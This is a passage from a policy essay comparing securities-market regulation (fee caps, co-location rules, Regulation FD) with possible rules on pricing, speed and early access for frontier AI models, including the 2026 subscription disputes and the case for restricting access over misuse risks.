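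In September 2024 the SEC voted to cut the cap to 10 mils and to reduce the smallest price step for some stocks from a cent to half a cent. A fee above 25 mils would have exceeded half the new step and made displayed prices misleading. A cap below 2 mils would have left exchanges with less than they were keeping after rebates. The SEC chose a number between these limits, close to what alternative trading systems charged. The exchanges sued, but in *Cboe Global Markets, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025) the D.C. Circuit upheld the cap, ruling that the SEC could rely on reasoned judgement and did not need statistical proof that 10 mils was right.

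The old cap still applies. On 11 June, the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed the lower 10-mil cap until November 2027 because firms had too many other system changes to make. The SEC proposed repealing the trade-through rule on the same day. In *Statement Regarding Minimum Pricing Increments And Access Fee Caps*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) told staff to review the fee caps by the end of the year. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reports that proposals could come in early 2027, so the 10-mil cap may never take effect.

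This history is discouraging for anyone who wants to cap token prices. The SEC first adopted a trial of a 10-mil cap in 2019, but the D.C. Circuit struck down the trial the next year, so the lower cap will be at least eight years late if it takes effect at all. AI prices change much faster. If a regulator had capped the price of Anthropic's Mythos models at its April level, the cap would have had no effect by December.

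Tokens are also a worse unit for a price cap than shares. A provider subject to a per-token cap could train its models to write longer answers, or change how they divide text into tokens, and charge more for the same work. And no law steers AI users to a particular provider the way the trade-through rule steers traders to a particular exchange.

### Scarce computing and queues

When an exchange lowers the price of its data, it can supply everyone who now wants it, but an AI provider may not have enough chips to do the same. Suppose a provider's chips can answer 100 million requests an hour, which is as many as customers want at the current price. If a regulator halves the price and demand rises to 150 million, the provider must delay or refuse a third of the requests until it gets more chips, which can take years. Price no longer determines who is served, so the provider decides through queues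 and usage limits, and it will be tempted to put its own products first.

A low price would give a provider less reason to serve API customers well, since in Besanson's model that incentive weakens when the provider has less API revenue to lose. A regulator that imposed one would also have to police speed, reliability and usage limits.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects the scarcity to last despite greater efficiency, which he argues makes last year's capabilities cheap while the newest ones keep getting more expensive. The fall in Mythos prices since he wrote is evidence against this, though not strong evidence, because a company can cut its price even if its costs haven't changed. Leicht's main remedy is to build more data centres, which would improve access more than any price rule if it happened quickly enough.

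Scarcity also makes high prices harder to interpret. Anthropic earns far more from its customers than it spends serving them, and by the D.C. Circuit's reasoning such a gap could indicate market power. But a shortage of chips produces the same gap in a competitive market, because customers bid up the price of the available capacity. The provider also has to pay for research out of that gap. A regulator would have to find out whether the provider had idle chips when it turned customers away. If it did, it could have served more people at a lower price.

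During shortages, a rule about sharing capacity would work better than a rule about price, because nobody would have to calculate the correct price of a token. If a provider had 20% less capacity than its customers wanted, the rule could require it to cut capacity for its own applications by the same proportion as for its API customers. When Google rationed Meta's use of Gemini, such a rule would have required Google to show that it was also cutting capacity for its own products. The rule would need exceptions for emergency services and for customers who had paid to reserve capacity, and a regulator would need access to the provider's internal records.

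### Discounts for some customers

Professionals paid three times as much as private investors for ArcaBook, although both received the same data. Exchanges can easily justify the difference, since the lower price brings in people who would not otherwise buy and serving them costs almost nothing. The $20,000 cap on a broker's fees worked as a volume discount, because a broker reached it at roughly 650 professional users and paid nothing for additional users.

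An AI subscription also charges a flat fee, but each additional request costs the provider money. Providers therefore set usage limits and have to tighten them when capacity runs short. Free tiers are even more vulnerable to these shortages. A law requiring providers to keep a free tier would take chips away from paying customers, and providers would probably comply by offering their smallest models.

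Discounts that reflect a provider's costs are easier to defend. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have charged half price for batches of requests that can wait up to a day. The delay lets the providers use chips that would otherwise be idle, and customers of any size can get the discount if they are willing to wait.

Some cloud companies also sell committed capacity, which a customer reserves for a month or longer and pays for even if it goes unused. The commitment helps the seller finance and plan its data centres, so a lower price is reasonable. But during a shortage, customers with reservations keep working while everyone else waits, and a small developer can rarely commit as much as a bank. An access duty could require providers to sell reservations in small amounts and leave some capacity unreserved.

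Discounts for volume alone are harder to justify, because the millionth token takes as much computing as the first. In 2023 the SEC proposed banning exchanges from giving such discounts on orders that brokers execute for clients, partly because the discounts pushed small brokers to send orders through larger competitors. An AI start-up that could get a good price only through a bigger rival would have the same problem.

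Exchanges must publish their discounts, while large AI customers negotiate many of theirs in private. Publishing these discounts in full would help small customers bargain. It could also help three or four large providers match each other's prices, so reporting the discounts confidentially to a regulator may be safer.

### Older models and delayed data

EU law requires trading venues to release their data free of charge 15 minutes after they first publish it. This rule is simple and sensible. Venues can still sell the live feed because dealers cannot trade on prices that are 15 minutes old, but those prices are good enough for a student or a saver checking a pension. ESMA later had to tell venues to provide the free data in a form people could use.

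An older model offered at a low price would be the obvious counterpart, and a good one for much ordinary work. The developers in Hua's study showed no clear loss when they fell back on Opus 4.8 in June. A duty to keep the previous model available at a low price would protect users like them from most of the harm of losing the newest one.

The comparison fails on cost, because a venue can give old prices to a million more people for almost nothing, while an older model needs chips for every answer. It may need more of them than a newer model of similar ability. Providers retire old models partly for this reason. Requiring providers to offer old models free, or very cheaply, would reduce the capacity available for new ones. A rule could sensibly require a provider to keep a model on sale for a fixed period after replacing it, at no more than its previous price.

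An older model also would not help the customers whom foreclosure hurts most. A company whose coding tool runs on last year's model, while the provider's own tool runs on this year's, is like a dealer working from delayed prices. Leicht makes a similar point about computer security, where attackers and defenders need the best model, not just a good one. Customers who can manage with less already have an equivalent of delayed data in open-weight models, which follow the best closed ones after a delay, so a legal duty would add little for them.

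### The subscription disputes of 2026

In early 2026 many people were using their AI subscriptions to run other companies' software. A popular example was OpenClaw, an agent that can work around the clock for its user. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a blog post on the disputes, Google restricted some Gemini subscribers' accounts without warning in mid-February because the subscribers had connected them to OpenClaw. A few days later Anthropic changed its terms so that customers could use a Claude subscription only in its own applications, but OpenAI let subscribers use their plans in several outside coding tools.

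Anthropic began to enforce its policy against OpenClaw in early April. Subscribers could still connect Claude to outside tools, but they had to buy extra usage or pay API rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reported that each subscriber received a one-time credit worth one month's subscription. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told users that Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for this use and was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. The Next Web (2026) reported that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running, and that heavy use would have cost over five times as much at API rates as under a subscription. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) described a wider conflict between users who want agents that run continuously and companies trying to control their costs and capacity.

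In May, Anthropic let subscribers use outside tools again but metered that use separately, and OpenAI took the opportunity to court Anthropic's dissatisfied customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Under terms announced for 15 June, the $20, $100 and $200 plans would each include a monthly credit for outside tools equal to the plan's price. Once they used up the credit, subscribers would pay API rates.

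Zed, which makes a code editor, warned its users that the separate meter would apply even to Claude Code if they ran it inside Zed. The same program would draw on a different allowance depending on where the customer used it. The separate meter also covered a Claude Code command for running tasks automatically, so Anthropic was at least partly targeting automated use, not simply separating its own software from other companies' software.

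### A margin-squeeze test

Competition lawyers call this kind of complaint a margin squeeze. It arises when a company sells an input to its rivals, competes with them for customers, and leaves so little room between the input price and its own retail price that an equally efficient rival would lose money. The test is whether the company's retail price is lower than what it charges rivals for the input plus its own cost of turning the input into the finished product.

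Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses Claude Code heavily. At five times the subscription price, the same use would cost a rival $1,000 through the API. Suppose also that Anthropic spends $20 a month per user on developing and supporting Claude Code, and that the rival is just as efficient. The rival's costs come to $1,020, so it loses $820 a month if it matches Anthropic's price.

The June terms do not change this for heavy users. The table gives the lowest monthly cost of the model for someone who uses only one tool, excluding what the rival charges for its own software.

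| Monthly use, valued at API rates | In Claude Code, on the $200 plan | In a rival's tool |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200 | $100 |
| $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $1,000 |

A customer who works only in the rival's tool gains nothing from the new credit, because $200 buys $200 of use, the same as through the API. The credit is valuable to people who also use Anthropic's own applications.

Anthropic could reply that heavy users are rare and that the test should average over all subscribers. If one in ten used $1,000 a month and the others used $80, the average would be $172. A rival with the same mix would have costs of $192 per subscriber and make $8 on each. But a new coding tool tends to attract people who program all day. If three in ten of its users were heavy, the rival would lose $176 per subscriber. The result of the test depends on a mix of customers that only Anthropic can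 see.

Anthropic has also argued that outside tools waste computing power. Claude Code is built to reuse text the model has already processed, which is much cheaper than processing it again. This is a good reason to charge wasteful tools more, but it doesn't justify the whole price gap. Even if a more efficient design cut the rival's bill by 40%, the rival would still pay $600. The argument is even weaker for Claude Code running inside Zed.

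A shortage of computing capacity is a better defence. At Anthropic's average serving cost, $1,000 of API use costs about $150 to serve, so Anthropic may not lose money on serving costs alone when a heavy subscriber pays $200. But API customers might have paid up to $1,000 for the same capacity. This explains why Anthropic would want to limit heavy use, but not why heavy use should be cheaper in Claude Code than in a rival's tool, since both occupy the same chips.

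Competition law gives rivals limited help against a margin squeeze. The EU's Court of Justice treated a margin squeeze as an abuse in its own right in cases involving Deutsche Telekom (2010) and TeliaSonera (2011). But only a dominant company can commit this abuse, and OpenAI's open offer to Anthropic's subscribers suggests that those subscribers had an alternative. In the United States, the Supreme Court decided in *linkLine* (2009) that a company with no duty to sell an input to its rivals cannot be liable merely for leaving them too small a margin. An access duty could remove that obstacle, depending on how legislators wrote it.

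They would also have to choose a remedy. A lower API price would lengthen queues when chips were short, and a higher subscription price would hurt the users the law was meant to protect. A better remedy would let subscribers use their existing allowance in any tool that met published standards for efficiency and security. Anthropic would still control the size of the allowance, so an agent that ran all night would use it up sooner. OpenAI has already shown that a provider can open its subscriptions to outside tools.

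## Rules on speed and early access

Two companies can pay the same price for the same model and still compete on unequal terms if one gets faster answers or got the model earlier. Financial markets have had similar problems, so regulators limit the speed advantages that exchanges sell, which often last only millionths of a second, and restrict who may hear important news before the public. The rules on news fit AI better, because companies that get a model early can stay ahead for months.

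### Equal speed on exchanges

When two orders have the same price, an exchange fills the earlier one first, so traders want their computers as close as possible to the exchange's. Many exchanges rent out space in their data centres, a service called co-location. Light covers about 200 metres of optical fibre in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so a trader with 100 metres less cable than a rival is half a microsecond ahead.

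EU law removes this advantage. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/573* (2017) requires a trading venue to give everyone who buys the same co-location service the same conditions, including cable length. The venue must also monitor connection times, publish its fees and its procedure for allocating space, and let customers buy co-location on its own. It does not have to add space when the data centre is full. It may also sell several grades of speed, so equal treatment applies only among traders who pay for the same grade.

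American exchanges must file their co-location terms with the SEC. The SEC (2014) found that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had sold co-location on different terms to different customers without a rule on file. It also found that NYSE had sent data on closing orders to its floor brokers earlier than its rules allowed. NYSE and its affiliates paid $4.5 million for these and other violations, without admitting or denying the findings.

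An earlier case dealt with the timing of market data. American exchanges must send their quotes and trades to a public feed that combines data from all of them, and they may also sell the data through private feeds. From June 2008 to July 2011, NYSE released data to private customers before sending it to the public feed, according to The Race to the Bottom's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC, and NYSE Euronext* (2012). The gap ranged from a few milliseconds to, occasionally, several seconds. NYSE paid $5 million, the SEC's first financial penalty against an exchange, according to NYU Law's record of the case.

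The causes were technical. One private feed passed through fewer systems, another bypassed a system that sometimes ran slowly, and a software fault delayed the public feed when trading was heavy. The SEC still found a violation, because its rule prohibits exchanges from sending data to private customers "any sooner" than to the public feed. It found a separate violation because NYSE had deleted its timing data after three days. Under similar rules, an AI provider could not excuse faster service for its own application as an accident of engineering, and it would have to keep good records.

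The standard covers only the moment when an exchange sends its data. Combining data from different exchanges delays the public feed, so customers of private feeds still receive the data first.

### Delays and batch auctions

The exchange IEX tries to make speed matter less. Every incoming order passes through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which causes most of a 350-microsecond delay. IEX's own computers read prices from other exchanges without this delay.

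Suppose a hidden order on IEX offers shares at a price that automatically follows the market, currently $10.00. The price elsewhere rises to $10.01, and a fast trader tries to buy at $10.00 before IEX has updated the order. The trader's order takes 350 microseconds to pass through a coil of cable, and by then IEX has raised the price. An ordinary displayed order isn't protected in this way, because its owner has to send a message through the same coil to change the price. The fast trader can still buy at $10.00 if their order enters the coil before that message.

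The SEC approved the design in 2016 and found that it did not discriminate unfairly. No user can avoid the delay "for a fee or otherwise", according to CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts. Rival exchanges and trading firms objected that the design would encourage traders to hide their orders, leaving less information in public prices. The trade-through rule requires other exchanges to respect IEX's displayed prices despite the delay. The SEC proposed repealing the rule in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), and repeal would end this obligation.

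*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, a 2015 paper by Budish, Cramton and Shim, proposed a more radical change. An exchange would run batch auctions, collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matching them at a single price. Suppose a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news raises their value to $10.05. On a normal exchange, the first trader to reach the offer can buy the shares at the old price and make $50. In a batch auction, the dealer usually has time to withdraw the offer. If the dealer doesn't, the traders who want the shares must outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $10.05.

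If an exchange matched orders once every tenth of a second (100,000 microseconds), a trader who is 10 microseconds faster than a rival would gain only when news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Spending millions of dollars to gain those microseconds would no longer make sense. But major stock exchanges still match orders continuously.

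### What trading races cost

Ordinary market data records the trader who wins a race but not the traders who lose, because it omits orders that arrive too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) fills this gap with the London Stock Exchange's internal messages, obtained through a regulator's legal power to demand information. The messages include failed attempts to trade at an old price and failed attempts to cancel an order at that price. They cover the 350 largest British companies for nine weeks in autumn 2015.

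Each of the 100 largest stocks had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds. These races accounted for 22% of trading volume in those stocks. A typical race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth lost money for the winner, judged by prices one second later. Six firms won 82% of the races.

Dealers who expect to lose some races charge everybody a little more. The study estimates this cost at 0.0053% of trading outside races, or £53 on a trade of £1 million. Investors paid just over £300 in total to trade that amount immediately, so ending the races would cut the cost by about 17%. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, but that figure is weaker than the others because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange. Budish also helped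 invent the remedy whose benefits the study measures, although the method is clear and the raw data came from the exchange.

Defenders of fast trading argue that speed improves prices. A dealer who can quickly cancel an old offer takes less risk and can offer investors a better price, and fast traders bring prices in different markets into line. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has cut investors' costs, although mostly before the late 2000s. But the argument is weak for a race between firms that have all seen the same news. Without the winner, the next firm would have corrected the price a few microseconds later, a delay no ordinary investor would have noticed.

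### Paying for faster answers

Anthropic sells an optional fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates output up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the normal price, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that customers get the same model, with the same quality of answers.

Suppose the normal service produces 80 tokens a second. An answer of 10,000 tokens then takes 125 seconds and, at $40 per million tokens, costs 40 cents, plus the cost of the input. Fast mode could deliver the answer in 50 seconds for 80 cents. Saving 75 seconds could matter to a trader who uses a model to interpret a company's results as soon as they appear, but would matter little to a law firm that wants a contract summarised.

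The premium used to be much higher. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price (Willison, 2026, *Claude*). Since 2025, OpenAI has charged more per token for a priority service with shorter and more consistent delays.

Fast mode resembles co-location in that anyone can buy it at a published price, but Anthropic has not always sold it that way. When it offered a fast mode for Opus 4.8, every developer using Claude Code with extra usage enabled could use it. API customers had to ask their account manager or, if they had none, join a waitlist, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 waitlist*. Makers of rival coding tools buy through the API, so Claude Code users could get fast mode while a rival was still waiting to offer it.

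Anthropic described this as a limited preview, and it may not have had enough chips for everyone. The EU's co-location rules would not require Anthropic to add capacity, but they would require it to publish how it allocated the capacity it had. A provider subject to such rules could not reserve a faster service for its own application and leave API customers in a queue.

An AI rule would also have to protect the normal service. A provider can speed up answers by having each chip handle fewer requests at once, which leaves less capacity for other customers. It could therefore make fast mode more attractive by letting the normal service get slower. If the provider had to publish the normal service's speed every month, customers could see whether this was happening.

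### Who gets new models first

A head start is the time between when some users get a model and when others can get it. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had a head start of about two months before the public got Fable 5, and security companies outside the group had to wait until October for a formal way to apply for a less restricted Mythos model. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol lasted only weeks. In September OpenAI announced it would at first restrict the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

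The US government can also get access to a model up to 30 days before trusted partners do. Axios' *Scoop* reported that officials have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. A provider's own staff may already have been using such a model for some time.

Providers publish little about this internal use. When Anthropic launched fast mode in February, it mentioned that its own teams had already been building with it, but Willison's account gives no start date. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay written in mid-2026 for AI safety researchers, predicts that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. The essay suggests that before Mythos, the lag was usually a matter of weeks.

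The essay also argues that the same delay will matter more if AI progress accelerates. It uses a forecast in which the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028 and 84 times as fast in February 2029. Outsiders, using models three months older, would work about 2 times as fast on the first date and 9 times as fast on the second. Insiders' advantage would therefore grow from 1.4 times to more than 9 times. The essay concedes that these figures probably overstate the gap, since many outsiders do other kinds of work.

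Its author also feared that Mythos-level models might be the last the public could buy, but put the chance at only about 10%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable to everyone. But a release does not always give outsiders equal access. In the discussion of the essay, one participant wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, could use Fable only with the model's restrictions on AI research in place. A provider's staff may not face the same restrictions.

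### How a head start adds up

The harm from a head start depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two months after Fable 5.1 (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). Suppose a provider finishes a new model every 60 days and gives each one to its partners immediately.

If partners get a 30-day head start, outsiders are behind for the first 30 days after each release to partners and level for the next 30, so they are behind half the time. If the head start is 90 days, outsiders never catch up. Partners get model A on day 0 and model B on day 60, while outsiders get model A on day 90. When outsiders get model B on day 150, partners have had model C for 30 days.

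| Head start, with a new model every 60 days | Share of time outsiders are behind | How far behind they are |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Level |
| 30 days | Half | One model |
| 60 days | All | One model |
| 90 days | All | One model half the time, two models the other half |

The share of time that outsiders spend behind is the head start divided by the interval between models, up to 100%. If the interval fell to 30 days, even a 30-day head start would keep outsiders permanently behind. A legal limit set in days could therefore become useless as development sped up.

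The calculation gives every new model equal weight. Being one model behind may be a small disadvantage if the two models are similar, as it apparently was for the developers in Hua's study who went back to Opus 4.8. It would be a much bigger disadvantage after a large improvement, such as the one Mythos Preview brought to security work.

### News that only a few people know

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American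 standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

This information could move prices, because banks, software companies and cryptocurrencies all rely on cryptography. Bloomingbit reported a sharp fall in Bitcoin's price. A small number of researchers, executives and officials knew about the discoveries for some time before the announcement, and any of them could have profited by selling Bitcoin early. There is no public evidence that anyone did, but outsiders cannot check without knowing when the discoveries took place.

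Under Regulation FD, which the US SEC adopted in 2000, a listed company that deliberately gives some investors or analysts important information about itself must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must tell the public promptly, usually within a day. It may still speak privately to its lawyers and to anyone who agrees to keep the information confidential.

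Regulation FD would not cover most of what an AI provider discovers, because it applies to a company's information about itself. A provider that told a hedge fund about a flaw in another company's software would probably not violate the regulation. Insider trading law has a similar gap because it mainly punishes people who trade in breach of a duty of confidence, such as an employee who secretly trades on an employer's discovery. A partner that traded on a model's findings with the provider's permission would probably not breach any duty.

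Publishing the cryptographic weaknesses immediately would have been a poor solution, since it could have helped attackers. Anthropic has published less dangerous findings in full. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), released in July, describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. The attacks did not affect systems in use. When publication is too risky, people who know about a discovery should be barred from trading until it can be published safely. EU law already requires listed companies to keep lists showing who has inside information and when each person got it. AI providers could keep similar lists for these discoveries and show them to financial regulators in confidence.

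### Useful work and profits taken from rivals

A head start in AI can create new value, while a head start in trading mostly transfers money, and this difference affects every rule on early access. The £2 that a trader wins in a typical race comes largely from whoever was still offering the old price. Ending the race therefore does society almost no harm, and it saves the money that firms spend on getting faster. A company that uses a better model earlier may write software or find a drug sooner, and most of that gain comes from new work.

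Suppose a month of early access is worth $1 million to a partner. The partner earns $700,000 by doing useful work sooner and $300,000 by taking customers from rivals who lack the model. Making the partner wait protects the rivals' $300,000 but delays $700,000 of useful work. Slowing everyone down, as IEX does, would be even more wasteful for AI. IEX's users lose 350 microseconds, which hardly any investor would miss, but every AI customer would lose working time waiting for slower answers.

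Some uses of AI are much closer to a trading race. If two funds use models to read the same company announcement, the faster fund's profit comes mostly from other traders. Two start-ups racing to launch the same product fall in between, because customers get the product a little sooner but one company may take nearly the whole market. A good rule would let partners do useful work early while limiting what they can take from rivals.

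### Simultaneous release

The simplest rule would require a provider to release each model to everyone at the same time. Anthropic came close to this in November, when it released Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, on its API and on three large cloud platforms on the same day, according to Vonk. It also released Mythos 5.2 that day, with fewer restrictions for approved security customers. Judging by the published dates, those customers did not get earlier access.

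A rule that everyone must get access at the same time would prevent a provider from giving defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same model. It would also make testing with outside customers difficult. A narrower rule would apply the standard from the NYSE case to the provider's own products. The provider could not put a model into an application it sells before offering the model to API customers. If a model was too dangerous for general sale, the provider would have to give approved competitors access when its own application got it. This rule would address foreclosure directly, and Anthropic's November release shows that it is practical. The provider's staff could still use a model internally, which they must do to build and test it.

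### A maximum head start

A legislature could instead let partners have early access but limit how long it lasts. If partners got a new model every 60 days, a 30-day limit would give outsiders the same model as partners half the time. Tying the limit to the next model would be better than setting a number of days. A provider could not give partners a new model until it had released the previous one to the public, so outsiders would never be more than one model behind.

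A fixed limit could also force a provider to release a dangerous model when the limit expired. The provider would need a way to extend the restriction by explaining why the danger remained. Someone independent would have to review that explanation, because otherwise providers would ask for more time at the end of every head start.

A provider could also avoid the limit by dropping its partners and keeping the model for itself. Outsiders would be worse off, since they would still lack the model and fewer independent companies would have it. A limit on partners would therefore work only if a rule also covered the provider's own products.

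### Limits on what partners may do

Regulation FD lets people hear news early if they agree to keep it confidential. An AI rule could similarly let partners use a model early for the purpose that justified the head start, but not to gain an advantage over competitors. For example, a bank could use the model to repair its own software, but not to develop products for sale until other companies had the model too.

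This would work well for organisations such as banks and hospitals, which do not sell security, but badly for security companies such as CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks. If they could not use the model commercially to protect their customers, most of the benefit to defenders would disappear. It would be better to admit their qualified competitors as well, so that early access did not favour one security company over another.

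A ban on trading would be easier to apply to everyone. A partner that used the model to find a serious flaw in another company's software could not trade that company's shares until the flaw became public. JPMorganChase, a founding partner in Glasswing, is both a large user of software and a large trader of shares. Nothing suggests that it has misused what it learned, and banks already have to keep confidential information away from their traders. Investigators would still need to know who had used the model and when. According to Axios, the government's framework for testing models already calls for such detailed logs during its review, so the technical burden should be manageable.

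### Publishing dates

Rules could also require providers to publish the dates when staff began using each model for ordinary work, when the first partner got it, and when it went on general sale. This would cost very little, and outsiders would no longer have to guess how long a provider had used a model internally before selling it. A customer could see whether a provider's coding tool had benefited from months of work with a model that rival toolmakers could not buy.

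Providers would object that the dates reveal how quickly they are progressing. Publishing the dates only after a model's general release would reduce this problem, because competitors could by then test the model themselves. Providers could report the dates of sensitive discoveries, such as the cryptographic weaknesses, to a regulator in confidence. Models that are never released would need a separate deadline, perhaps six months after staff began using them, so that providers could not avoid disclosure by withholding them.

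The start of internal use is the hardest date to define. Developers train a model in stages and test many unfinished versions, so the date an employee first tried one would be a poor marker. A better one would be the date staff first relied on a version for work other than building or testing that model. A provider could still run a small trial for months and call it testing, so the rule should also limit how many staff can take part before the trial counts as internal use.

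## The case for restricting access, and its costs

A duty to provide access would need an exception for danger, because some people will use a frontier model to hurt others. Providers and governments give four reasons for restricting access: one user can harm many people, defenders need time to repair software, competitors can copy a model by training on its answers, and a release is hard to reverse. These reasons justify different restrictions, and most restrictions also shut out people who pose no threat.

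### One user can harm many people

Collateral can cover a clearing house's losses, but someone who uses a model to shut down hospitals could never repay the damage. The victims also have no contract with that person or with the provider. Suppose a million customers each gain $1,000 a year from a capability, and one of them uses it to cause $5 billion of damage while the rest use it honestly. The customers gain $1 billion in total, but society suffers a net loss of $4 billion.

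Such misuse has already happened. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a case that Anthropic disclosed. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group combined a commercially available model with the group's own software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Restricting only the newest models would not have stopped the group, because ordinary access was enough.

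Researchers have proposed two ways to limit misuse without withholding a model from everyone. In 2022, Toby Shevlane argued for "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an interface it can monitor and limit, such as an API with safeguards. The other proposal, "differential access", is meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that developers promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage who gets medium-risk ones, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default.

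Both proposals restrict access to certain capabilities more than they restrict who can be a customer. A company that fails a security check can still use the model to write contracts or design furniture. The misuse argument therefore supports blocking dangerous requests and checking the people who need to make them, but it rarely supports refusing a customer altogether.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

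The fear in biology is that a model could teach an amateur to do what now takes years of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. In summer 2025, they worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without instruction, on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

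Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells and tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

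The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into virologists, but weak evidence that AI made no difference, since only nine people finished. They had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

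The result may also not hold for later models. Providers have since replaced every model in the trial, and some of those models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences. People have also become better at using AI, whereas 40% of the trial participants with access to it never showed it a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

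A provider can reasonably restrict advanced biology while this uncertainty lasts. But it should repeat such trials with new models, because otherwise neither a customer nor a regulator could show that the restriction was unnecessary.

### Time for defenders to repair software

The argument for a head start in computer security depends on how much the new model adds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of the latter, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described GPT-5.5 as matching Mythos. Epoch AI attributes that impression partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos,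 and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search probably rose too, helped by Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

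A model's lead in building attacks is a better reason to delay access to it than a lead in finding flaws would be, because criminals need a working attack, while defenders can repair a flaw without one. A working attack does help defenders prove that the flaw is real.

### What defenders did with the time

Seven months after Glasswing began, the security firm VulnCheck judged the results poor. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counted 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic had listed in open-source software, of which 217 were marked as fixed. The German technology site KIberblick compared these figures with Anthropic's own dashboard in *Glasswing* (2026) and found more repairs, 629. Anthropic had by then reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired about one in eight.

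That is still a low rate, and the delay begins at Anthropic, which cannot check its findings fast enough. The company wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. But the public figures leave out the flaws that Glasswing's members repaired in their own products, which may be the larger benefit. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports that Microsoft, a founding member, averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June and published 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited one of those flaws when Microsoft published. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how many of them were found by Mythos.

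VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the programme was meant to repair flaws before criminals discovered them, so a low number could equally mean that it worked. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ends its article with an advertisement for its products.

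Across all software, attacks have increased. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws has therefore roughly doubled too. Other counts of exploited flaws rose less. Additions to the US government's list went up 37%. Google's researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026), so the monthly rate rose by two-thirds.

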